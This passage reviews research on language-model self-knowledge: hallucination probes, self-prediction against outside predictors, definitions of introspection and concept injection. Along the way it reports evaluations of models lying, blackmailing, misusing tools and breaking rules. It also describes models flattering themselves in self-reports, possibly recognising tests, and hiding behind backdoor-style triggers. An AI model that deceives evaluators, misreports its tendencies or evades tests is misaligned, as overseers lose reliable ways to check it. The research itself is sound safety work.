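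Counting a person's Wikipedia page views detects unassociated errors nearly as well as reading the model's hidden states. A probe with a high AUROC on obscure people may therefore have learned mainly to recognise obscure people.

Refusal training gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its right answers to other questions. It then refused 82% of new questions on which the original model had made such errors. A second version, trained to refuse questions with associated errors, refused only 33% of new questions of that type. The first version refused questions with associated errors about as often as questions the original model had got right (28% and 29.5%), as we would expect if associated errors and right answers look alike inside the model.

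Part of the contrast follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. By definition, the name mattered less for unassociated errors than for the average right answer, so it isn't surprising that a probe can find an internal difference. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but found the same contrast when they disrupted the model's hidden states instead. They also chose the threshold, and a lower one would have counted more errors as associated and might have changed how hard those errors were to detect.

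Their conclusion that hidden states "mainly reflect" recall rather than truth seems fair for these prompts, but the last-token probe still did well above chance on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). That probe also seems to have used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the answer itself, so a probe placed there might detect more associated errors.

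### The mix of mistakes changes the score

An AUROC on a normal dataset combines both types of error. If a share s of the wrong answers are unassociated, then a share s of the pairs of right and wrong answers that it compares involve an unassociated error, and the rest involve an associated one. For one probe and one set of right answers, this gives:

AUROC on all errors = s × AUROC on unassociated errors + (1 − s) × AUROC on associated errors

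Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones, which are round numbers close to those Cheang and colleagues found. In their full set of prompts, 84% of Llama-3-8B's errors were unassociated, so the probe would score 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.60, or about 0.85, overall.

The mix is different for well-known people. In the most popular of the researchers' three groups, the model got 52% of the questions right, made associated errors on 14% and unassociated errors on 34%. In the least popular group, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%. The table shows what the same probe would score on each mix.

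| Errors in the test | Share that are unassociated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Least popular people | 99% | 0.90 |
| All people | 84% | 0.85 |
| Most popular people | 71% | 0.81 |
| Associated errors only | 0% | 0.60 |

Two teams could therefore test the same probe on the same model, report scores of 0.90 and 0.60, and disagree about how well the model's hidden states show when its answer is wrong.

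The calculation assumes that the probe's performance on each type of error does not depend on who the question is about, which may not be true. It is also a little optimistic, because when Cheang and colleagues trained a detector on both types of error together, its AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

A good average score can also hide a change in which mistakes reach the user. If the model trained to refuse unassociated errors were given 100 questions about the most popular people, and refused each type of answer at the same rate as it did overall, it would still answer about 37 of the 52 questions it originally got right, 10 of the 14 it answered with associated errors, and 6 of the 34 it answered with unassociated errors. Accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 52% to about 69%. But associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, would rise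 from 29% of all errors to about 62%.

### A small model that sees only the question

The page-view result raises the question of whether probes need the model's hidden states. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested this in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They gave the questions to sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict which questions Llama-3-8B-Instruct would get right. sBERT had no access to Llama's hidden states and was too small to store many facts itself.

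Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Several shortcuts make this possible:

- Subject: if a model is good at science and bad at history, recognising the subject is enough to do better than chance.
- Format: a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time, but it will almost never guess an open answer.
- Faulty marking: if a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field accepts only "physics", the grader will reject other correct answers, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

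Orgad and colleagues' probe may have used another shortcut. One of their datasets asks which of two professions a pronoun refers to, and models often follow gender stereotypes when answering. The probe scored 0.92 on this dataset for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it already scored 0.82 at the end of the question, before the model answered. The probe may have been detecting sentences that go against a stereotype.

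Seo and colleagues estimated how much of a probe's performance was specific to the model by subtracting the small encoder's AUROC from the probe's. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the probe scored 0.89 and the encoder 0.83, a difference of only 0.06. When the researchers tested on subjects missing from the training data, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58, but the probe's advantage doubled to about 0.13. With shortcuts like these removed, the advantage ranged from 0.07 to 0.18 across datasets.

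That result challenges how researchers have interpreted probe scores, but it doesn't rule out self-knowledge. The subtraction may even overstate it, because it assumes that the small encoder, sBERT, picks up everything useful about the question. A larger model might detect difficult questions that sBERT misses. A stricter test would compare the model with an outside predictor that has as much knowledge.

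### An equally capable outsider

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made that comparison with two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained each model, rather than a probe, to predict whether its own and the other model's answers to MMLU questions were right. This resembles Kadavath and colleagues' test of two smaller models, in which P(IK) seemed to measure mostly general difficulty.

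When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged both its own and Llama's more accurately than Llama did. Qwen was also the stronger model, scoring 83.5% on MMLU to Llama's 78.3%, so it could more often work out the right answer itself. When the models had to predict success from the question alone, Llama's predictions about itself were correct 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were correct 78.2% of the time.

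Those two figures are weaker evidence than they seem because Llama got about 78% of the questions right. As with AwarenessBench, a predictor that always gave the same answer would have done about as well as either model. AUROC would have been a better measure. However, Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models and with models they hadn't trained to make predictions.

They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on marked answers from eight models. This version predicted Qwen3-8B's successes better than one trained only on Qwen3-8B's own answers (AUROC 0.867 versus 0.835), but it had also seen about eight times as many marked answers. The result shows that other models' track records are useful, but it doesn't rule out that a model has special information about itself.

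A test on Phi-3-mini is more convincing. The predictor scored 0.876 without having trained on that model's answers, while a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini scored 0.853. Learning which answers tend to be right can evidently help more than learning about one model.

The predictor also transferred better than Orgad and colleagues' probes, at least by one measure. After training on MMLU, it reached an AUROC of 0.896 on trivia, about the same as a predictor trained on trivia. Its calibration did not transfer, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023. Adjusting its scores using 5% of the trivia data reduced the ECE to 0.031. Both datasets mostly test factual knowledge, and the predictor could judge the answers for itself, so these results don't contradict the finding that probes transfer poorly between different skills.

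### Questions where the models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons on a whole dataset can hide a model's special information about itself. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained two kinds of probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. A self-probe read that model's hidden states at the end of the question, and an outside probe read another model's hidden states for the same question.

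On the full test sets, self-probes generally did no better than the best outside probes. Gemma was an exception on factual questions, but its hidden states were also usually the best for predicting the other models' successes, so its advantage could come from representing questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference to models often succeeding and failing on the same questions. Two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so an outside probe can predict one model's successes by detecting the other's. Suppose two models each get half of the questions right and have the same result on 80% of them. A probe that perfectly detects the second model's successes, and nothing else, would predict the first model's with an AUROC of 0.80. A self-probe that also scored 0.80 would seem to have no advantage, even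 if it used completely different information.

To remove this effect, the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a retrained outside probe could have learned to detect whether the second model was right and predict the opposite for the first, which would always be correct.

Self-probes now did better on all three factual datasets for all three models. Their advantage was close to zero in the early layers and began to grow at around layers 10 to 15. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from retrieving facts, since models differ in which facts they have learned.

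The self-probes showed no advantage on either maths dataset, and outside probes usually did better on one of them, GSM1K. The difficulty of a maths problem may depend mostly on its structure, which any model can detect. The GSM1K evidence is limited, though, because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

### What the 5% measures

Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage on factual questions as about 5%. This doesn't mean that self-probes were right 5% more often, or that their AUROC was 0.05 higher. It is the share of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score that the self-probe covered:

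gap closed = (self-probe AUROC − best outside probe AUROC) / (1 − best outside probe AUROC)

If the outside probe scores 0.50 and the self-probe 0.525, the self-probe has closed 5% of the gap to a perfect score. The actual differences in AUROC were about this small. In a version of the analysis that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the differences for the original three models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers, and from 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. Adding the larger model also left the average advantage on one factual dataset, Mintaka, statistically significant for only one of the three models. The size of a model's advantage therefore depends partly on which other models it is compared with.

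Questions where models disagree also tend to be near the limit of what the models know, and a probe trained on ordinary questions might behave differently there. Ashuach and colleagues reply that this would hurt self-probes and outside probes about equally. They say the outside probes got much worse, while the self-probes kept a consistent advantage.

The published differences and percentages make it possible to check this, because together they imply the AUROC of each probe. These are approximate values for HotpotQA, one of the factual datasets, from the analysis that included Qwen-3-32B:

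| Model predicted | Self-probe, all questions | Outside probe, all questions | Self-probe, disagreements | Outside probe, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Both kinds of probe did much worse on the disagreements, with self-probes losing between 0.22 and 0.28 and outside probes only slightly more. For Gemma, the self-probes' advantage was almost the same on the disagreements (0.025) as on all questions (0.021). Most of the decline is therefore what we would expect if these questions were harder for both kinds of probe to predict, and the case for special information depends on the small remaining difference.

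The choice of questions could also cause some of that difference. An outside probe relies partly on signs that the outside model will succeed, because the two models usually succeed together. On questions where the models disagree, those signs are wrong, so the probe is misled as well as missing information about the model it predicts. The reply doesn't address this problem, because a general shift in difficulty would affect both kinds of probe and this problem affects only the outside probe.

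The result is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, because otherwise the outside probe would have nothing misleading to use. But the size of the gap doesn't measure how much a model's own hidden states would help with ordinary questions. A more direct test would train one probe on the outside model's hidden states and another on both models' hidden states, then compare them on the full dataset. Any improvement would measure what the model's own states contribute, without selecting questions that the outside probe is likely to get wrong.

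## Can a model predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can?

Training and testing probes takes work, so developers would often rather ask a model how it would behave. If a chatbot writes that it would never drop a correct answer just because a user objected, the claim might reflect something specific to that chatbot, or it might repeat what people generally write about chatbots. To tell these apart, researchers compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about the same model. The results depend heavily on who the outsider is, what they predict and whether the models were trained to make such predictions.

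### Two definitions of introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not do. They don't count this as introspection, because the model was most likely imitating how people describe their writing.

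A second example meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The model has no direct access to its temperature, but the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the style affected the answer. They offer this as an illustration, not a measurement, and note that the model's answers were not always right.

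*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading taken while they slept and concludes that they have a fever. The conclusion is right and the fever caused it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. The paper therefore requires privileged access, meaning that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The elephant report fails this test because anyone can read the sentence and guess the model's sampling temperature.

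Zakharova objects in *Missing the Subject* that a model using public text could be wrong about whose state it is judging. Comșa and Shanahan themselves point out that a model given another model's conversation history can continue the conversation as if it had taken part. It might then report the other model's high temperature as its own. Zakharova argues that genuine introspection rules out this kind of mistake.

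Song and colleagues also ran the temperature test on four newer models from OpenAI and Google. They asked for a factual, crazy or ordinary sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (World of Warcraft creatures), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature used for its own sentences and for the other models' sentences. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance on either.

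That result casts doubt on whether the ability meets even the first definition, which requires accuracy. A single correct report can meet that definition, but these models were not right often enough to rule out luck. The comparison was also slightly unfair to self-reports. The models wrote them at the temperature being tested, sometimes as high as 2, which adds randomness to the judgement, but they judged the finished sentences at temperature 0.

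### A model against a trained outsider

Binder and colleagues set a similar standard. They say a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. In practice, they gave the outsider many examples of the first model's behaviour.

The models had to predict properties of short answers, as in the "Kingdom of Nejd" example, without writing out any reasoning. At first, they did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common property. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on datasets left out of the training.

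| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Since each model beat the other at predicting itself, the advantage can't come from one of them being better at prediction in general. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

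Trained models also predicted how likely their different answers were. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time when asked for an animal, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On a task like this, training Llama on its own behaviour lowered its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour lowered the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so the models could not have learned from them how likely the other answers were.

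In another test, the researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, but the new training included no questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answers. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally work out "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer answers. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character.

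If simulation explains the result, it is unclear whether the result meets the stricter definition of introspection. Any third party with access to the model could run it on the prompt and read off the second character, with about the same amount of computation and almost no errors. Self-prediction would therefore not count under a literal reading of the definition, although Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access. Whether it counts depends largely on whether the third party may run the model or only study its past behaviour.

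### A model against its near-twin

Llama and GPT-4o also differ in their training data and design, so GPT-4o may simply be bad at imitating Llama. In their study of grammar, Song and colleagues therefore included nearly identical comparison models, such as versions of one model trained from different random starting values.

"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" measured how strongly each model preferred one sentence to another, both from the probabilities it assigned to them (its direct preference) and from its answers when asked (its stated preference). The study then correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match a nearly identical model's.

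The researchers found no such advantage on 294 sentence pairs where at least some models disagreed. Correlations between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's stated preferences did not match its own direct preferences significantly better than they matched those of very similar models. The researchers also found no advantage when models chose which of two words should continue a text, including texts made of nonsense or random words.

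However, the comparison with near-twins is less decisive than it looks. Song and colleagues looked for an advantage beyond what similarity between models would predict, but even a model that could state its direct preferences perfectly would not have one. Its stated preferences would match any other model's direct preferences exactly as well as its own direct preferences do. If a near-twin's direct preferences correlated with the model's at 0.98, the model's stated preferences would correlate with its own direct preferences at 1 and with the twin's at 0.98, which is the difference that similarity alone would predict.

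Two other findings are better evidence against privileged access. The correlations within each model were weak, and models' stated preferences matched unrelated models' probabilities slightly better than expected from how similar the models were. These findings suggest that the models' answers about grammar mostly reflect knowledge that many models share.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting conclusions:

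| | Binder and colleagues | Song and colleagues, grammar study |
|---|---|---|
| Training in self-prediction | 30,000 examples | None |
| What the model reports | A property of a short answer it would give | Which sentence or word is better |
| Comparison | A different model trained on the first one's behaviour | Models from almost identical to unrelated, with no extra training |
| Measure | Share of predictions that are right | Correlation between stated and direct preferences |

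Fine-tuning probably explains much of the conflict. Binder and colleagues also found little ability before training, so the studies mostly agree about models that haven't been trained to predict themselves.

A model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour also depends on the task. Binder and colleagues found that, even after training, models had no such advantage in predicting whether they would change their answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

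How much the choice of comparison model matters is less clear, because neither team trained a near-twin as the outsider. A researcher could train two versions of one model to predict the first version's behaviour, then test them on questions where the two behave differently. If the second version predicted just as well as the first, the advantage that Binder and colleagues found would probably come from similarity between models. Tests of whether models have privileged knowledge of their own correctness faced the same problem, because the models being compared mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions.

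### Nine tests of how models tend to behave

Safety decisions usually depend more on how a model tends to behave across many situations than on the second character of one answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict these tendencies, using nine evaluations that covered demographic bias, exam accuracy, giving in to pushback, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, passing customers to human staff, lying under pressure, and blackmail or similar harm.

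They tested twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning switched on and off. They divided each evaluation into conditions. In the evaluation of giving in to pushback, for example, each exam subject was a condition, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user insisted on a different one. They then correlated the predicted rates with the measured rates, so predictions scored well if they were higher for the conditions where the behaviour was more common.

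| Source of the prediction | Information provided | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
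| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | None, as no model is asked | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general did not. With the exact items, the difference between the two wordings was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). A small advantage for self-knowledge is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

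Plain self-reports scored so low partly because the models denied the behaviour in every condition. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero, and every model answered 0% for every condition on the tool-misuse test. When Blandfort and Pawar instead described two situations and asked the model in which one it was more likely to act, the average correlation rose to +0.22. The low scores therefore came partly from models not reporting differences they had some information about.

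The last two rows of the table have an unfair advantage, because averaging over several models cancels out some of each model's noise. A better comparison uses one model's answers about itself, which correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. In a smaller test, the researchers gave models measured histories to read, and the models predicted no better from their own history than from another model's.

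The descriptions addressed the models as "you", so the models could also have been simulating themselves when asked about AI agents in general, which could have hidden an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Rewriting everything except the test items in the third person did not reveal one. Self-predictions from the exact items then scored 0.37, and general predictions scored 0.38.

In one slightly more favourable result, self-predictions from the exact items still added some information after accounting for other models' behaviour, with a correlation of +0.12. Most of this information came from the tests of demographic bias and pushback. It may not be self-knowledge, because a model could have noticed something about the items that the other models' behaviour didn't capture.

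### How much there is to know

A correlation of 0.24 would be poor if a perfect predictor could reach 1, but good if noise limited everyone to 0.3. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation. They simulated repeated measurements of the model's behaviour and calculated how well these would agree:

noise ceiling = √(correlation between repeated measurements)

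If repeated measurements correlate at 0.64, the ceiling on a prediction's score is 0.8, so a prediction that scores 0.4 reaches half of that ceiling. The researchers dropped cases with a ceiling below about 0.71. In the remaining cases, self-predictions from the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, compared with 69% for predictions based on other models' measured behaviour.

They also estimated how much of a model's behaviour was specific to it:

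model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour / noise ceiling)²

With a ceiling of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 with other models' behaviour, this share is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. The share ranged from about 0.04 for exam accuracy to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. Models find the same exam subjects hard, so failing to show self-knowledge there is only weak evidence that they lack it. A failure on the airline test is stronger evidence, at least in principle.

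The airline results are uncertain because each model had only seven conditions. Self-predictions from the exact items scored higher than general ones on rule-breaking (+0.11 against −0.09) and on passing customers to staff (+0.22 against +0.02). But the average of other models' answers about themselves scored +0.24 and +0.21 on the same tests, so the improvement is not good evidence of self-knowledge.

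The agentic evaluations, in which a model acts over many steps, have other limits. The models usually saw only the opening of a task, so a model could predict badly because it couldn't foresee how a long interaction would unfold. Some of the newest models never misbehaved in some evaluations, which left no differences in behaviour to predict. Blandfort and Pawar excluded nine such cases and say these models might have recognised that they were being tested.

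For the blackmail scenarios, running the tested model on new scenarios predicted its behaviour better than asking the model to predict its own behaviour. Another model wrote the new scenarios from a short description. The tested model's behaviour in them had a correlation of +0.56 with its behaviour in the original scenarios, compared with +0.18 for self-predictions from the exact items. Across all nine evaluations, however, the average correlation from running models on new scenarios was only +0.14.

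Blandfort and Pawar committed to thirteen main claims before scoring the final test data, and three of them failed. One of the three was that self-knowledge would be concentrated in exam accuracy and tool misuse. The earlier data had shown a small advantage in those two areas, but the final test data did not.

### A flattering bias

Asking about the model itself did change the level of the predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predictions about "you" were 15 percentage points lower than predictions about AI agents in general when the model saw only a description, and 9 points lower when it saw the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, predictions about "you" were 7 points higher with only a description and 2 points higher with the exact items. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory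 than their main findings.

Models seem to answer a question about "you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and a question about AI agents with an estimate of how often something happens. In a paired comparison of individual items, the models gave exactly 0 for themselves and a higher number for AI agents in 27% of cases, and the reverse in 3%.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question when direct measurement is impossible, because it removes much of the bias. Reducing the bias improves the average prediction but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. With the exact items, the average error was 24 percentage points for the general question and 23 for the question about the model itself. On the lying test, answers to the general question overestimated the rate by 28 points, compared with 15 for the question about the model.

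### Can training fix this?

Blandfort and Pawar also gave four models the kind of training Binder and colleagues used. It greatly improved the models' predictions of single answers, raising Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 45.8% to 73.6% and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But it barely helped the models predict their general tendencies. The correlation for plain self-reports went from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. The two teams' results are therefore compatible, because models can learn to predict single answers without learning how they behave across many situations.

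They suggest that a model works out a single answer while processing the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that answer. The model never computes its average behaviour over hundreds of situations at once, so it may have no average to report. They have not tested this explanation by looking inside the models.

Another problem is that training a model directly on its own tendencies can change them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on how often they would answer "Yes" to various kinds of question, then measured their behaviour again. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions fitted its old behaviour (a correlation of 0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). The paper identifies Llama as the model that partly described its former self, but in its figures Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74).

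Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to keep a model's self-descriptions up to date as its behaviour changes. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if the hint were removed. The training examples described the original model's behaviour. A penalty discouraged the model from changing that behaviour, but it still changed somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that depended on how a story was framed, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role.

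Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better. So training on outdated examples can still produce self-descriptions that fit the model's current behaviour, as long as that behaviour hasn't moved too far from the examples.

The researchers also copied activations from one prompt to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and at 0.53 in the one trained without it, which suggests that the first model used much of the same computation to answer and to explain.

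This is some of the best evidence that a model's self-descriptions can depend on its own current behaviour. The pushback test, in which Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o, addressed a different question. Guo and colleagues compared a model's present behaviour with its past behaviour, and checked that the new behaviour was not simply easier for any outsider to learn. To establish privileged access, they would also need to show that the model explained its new behaviour better than an outsider trained on that behaviour.

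### Tendencies learned in fine-tuning

Models can also describe some of their tendencies without training in self-description. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour such as risk-taking. The models could then report that they were risk-seeking, even though the examples contained no such description and were not in the prompt.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tried this with more detailed preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might care a lot about natural light and dislike high ceilings. Each decision-maker chose the option with the higher total:

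total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here the w values are the weights and the a values are the option's attributes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights that the models had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute.

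| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Same model without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other decision-makers | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so a model could not guess them by common sense, and the original models' near-zero scores confirm this. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices in the conversation. Both facts make the result more informative than a model's unverified claim to be cautious or honest.

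But an outsider could estimate the weights from the 50 Macbeth choices used as training examples, so reporting them is not introspection by Binder and colleagues' definition. The models may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and used that fact both to choose and to report. The same objection applies to the risk-seeking models. Betley and colleagues also found that models described their own code as insecure. Song and colleagues suggest a further explanation for this result, which is that the original training data may already have linked such code with descriptions of it as dangerous.

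As Plunkett and colleagues describe them, neither of the experiments included an outsider trained on the same choices, a near-twin or a question about AI agents in general. One simple check would be whether GPT-4o's reports fit GPT-4o-mini's weights as well as they fit GPT-4o's own, since both models learned from the same examples. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that fine-tuning might have taught the models to report accurately as a side effect.

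The further training also improved reports about preferences the researchers hadn't taught, such as which cereal the fictional convict Jean Valjean would choose. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could more easily explain the accuracy of these reports, because another model might guess the same preferences. The researchers also seem to have estimated these weights before the further training, so the test doesn't show whether that training changed the models' choices, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments.

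Work on the mechanism supports the side-effect explanation. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reproduced trained self-descriptions by adding one fixed vector to a model's hidden states, much as concept injection does. Such a vector could make a model both write insecure code and describe its code as insecure, without the model checking its own behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the effect weakens when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger. Self-reports may therefore be least useful for finding behaviour that stays hidden in ordinary tests.

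## Can a model notice changes made inside it?

Concept injection tests a different kind of self-knowledge, whether a model can accurately report its own hidden states. Researchers add a known pattern to those states, so they know what an accurate report would include. Lindsey found that Anthropic's best models sometimes reported the pattern correctly. Other teams have since reproduced much of the effect in open models, whose weights anyone can download, but they disagree about how much of it comes from the models noticing a change.

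Developers sometimes add vectors to a model during safety tests, for example to stop it from recognising that it is being tested. This technique could fail if the model can tell that someone has interfered.

### How to inject a concept

Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its hidden state at one layer, just before the reply. He then subtracted the average hidden state for the same request about other words:

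v(bread) = h(bread) − average h(other words)

What remains is roughly what is specific to bread. To inject it, he added a multiple of this vector to the hidden states at the same layer while the model worked on a different text:

new h = h + α × v

The number α is the strength of the injection. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers. The bread request gives (4, 1, 3) and the other requests average (1, 1, 2), so the vector is their difference, (3, 0, 1). If α is 2, the injection adds 6 to the first number and 2 to the third.

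Researchers told the model in a prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model wrote its answer.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which a model writes an odd word and then infers from its own text that something is wrong. In one trial, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer.

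With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The rate at a typical setting would be lower. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect one, although that result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

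The model usually failed to report weak injections, and very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Sometimes the model denied detecting a concept that still influenced its reply. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no. He also changed the prompt to let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, in case it had been claiming detections just to talk about the injected concept. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

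Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier hidden states when they aren't asked to look for injections. Lindsey asked the model to say the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced reply didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on what it had computed before the reply.

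Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable and warns that the mechanisms could be shallow and narrow. He used only a few prompts, and injected concepts don't occur in training or normal use. The vivid details in the replies, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be made up. Only the detection and the name of the concept can be checked against what was injected.

### Asking after the injection has stopped

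In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector was still active while the model answered, so it could have influenced the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening of a conversation, then switched the injection off before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only through the information it had stored about the earlier text.

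The researchers also read the probability of "yes" instead of sampling answers. With a plain description of the experiment, the average probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone who sampled a few dozen answers would probably have seen only denials. They then added a document that explained how a model can use its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

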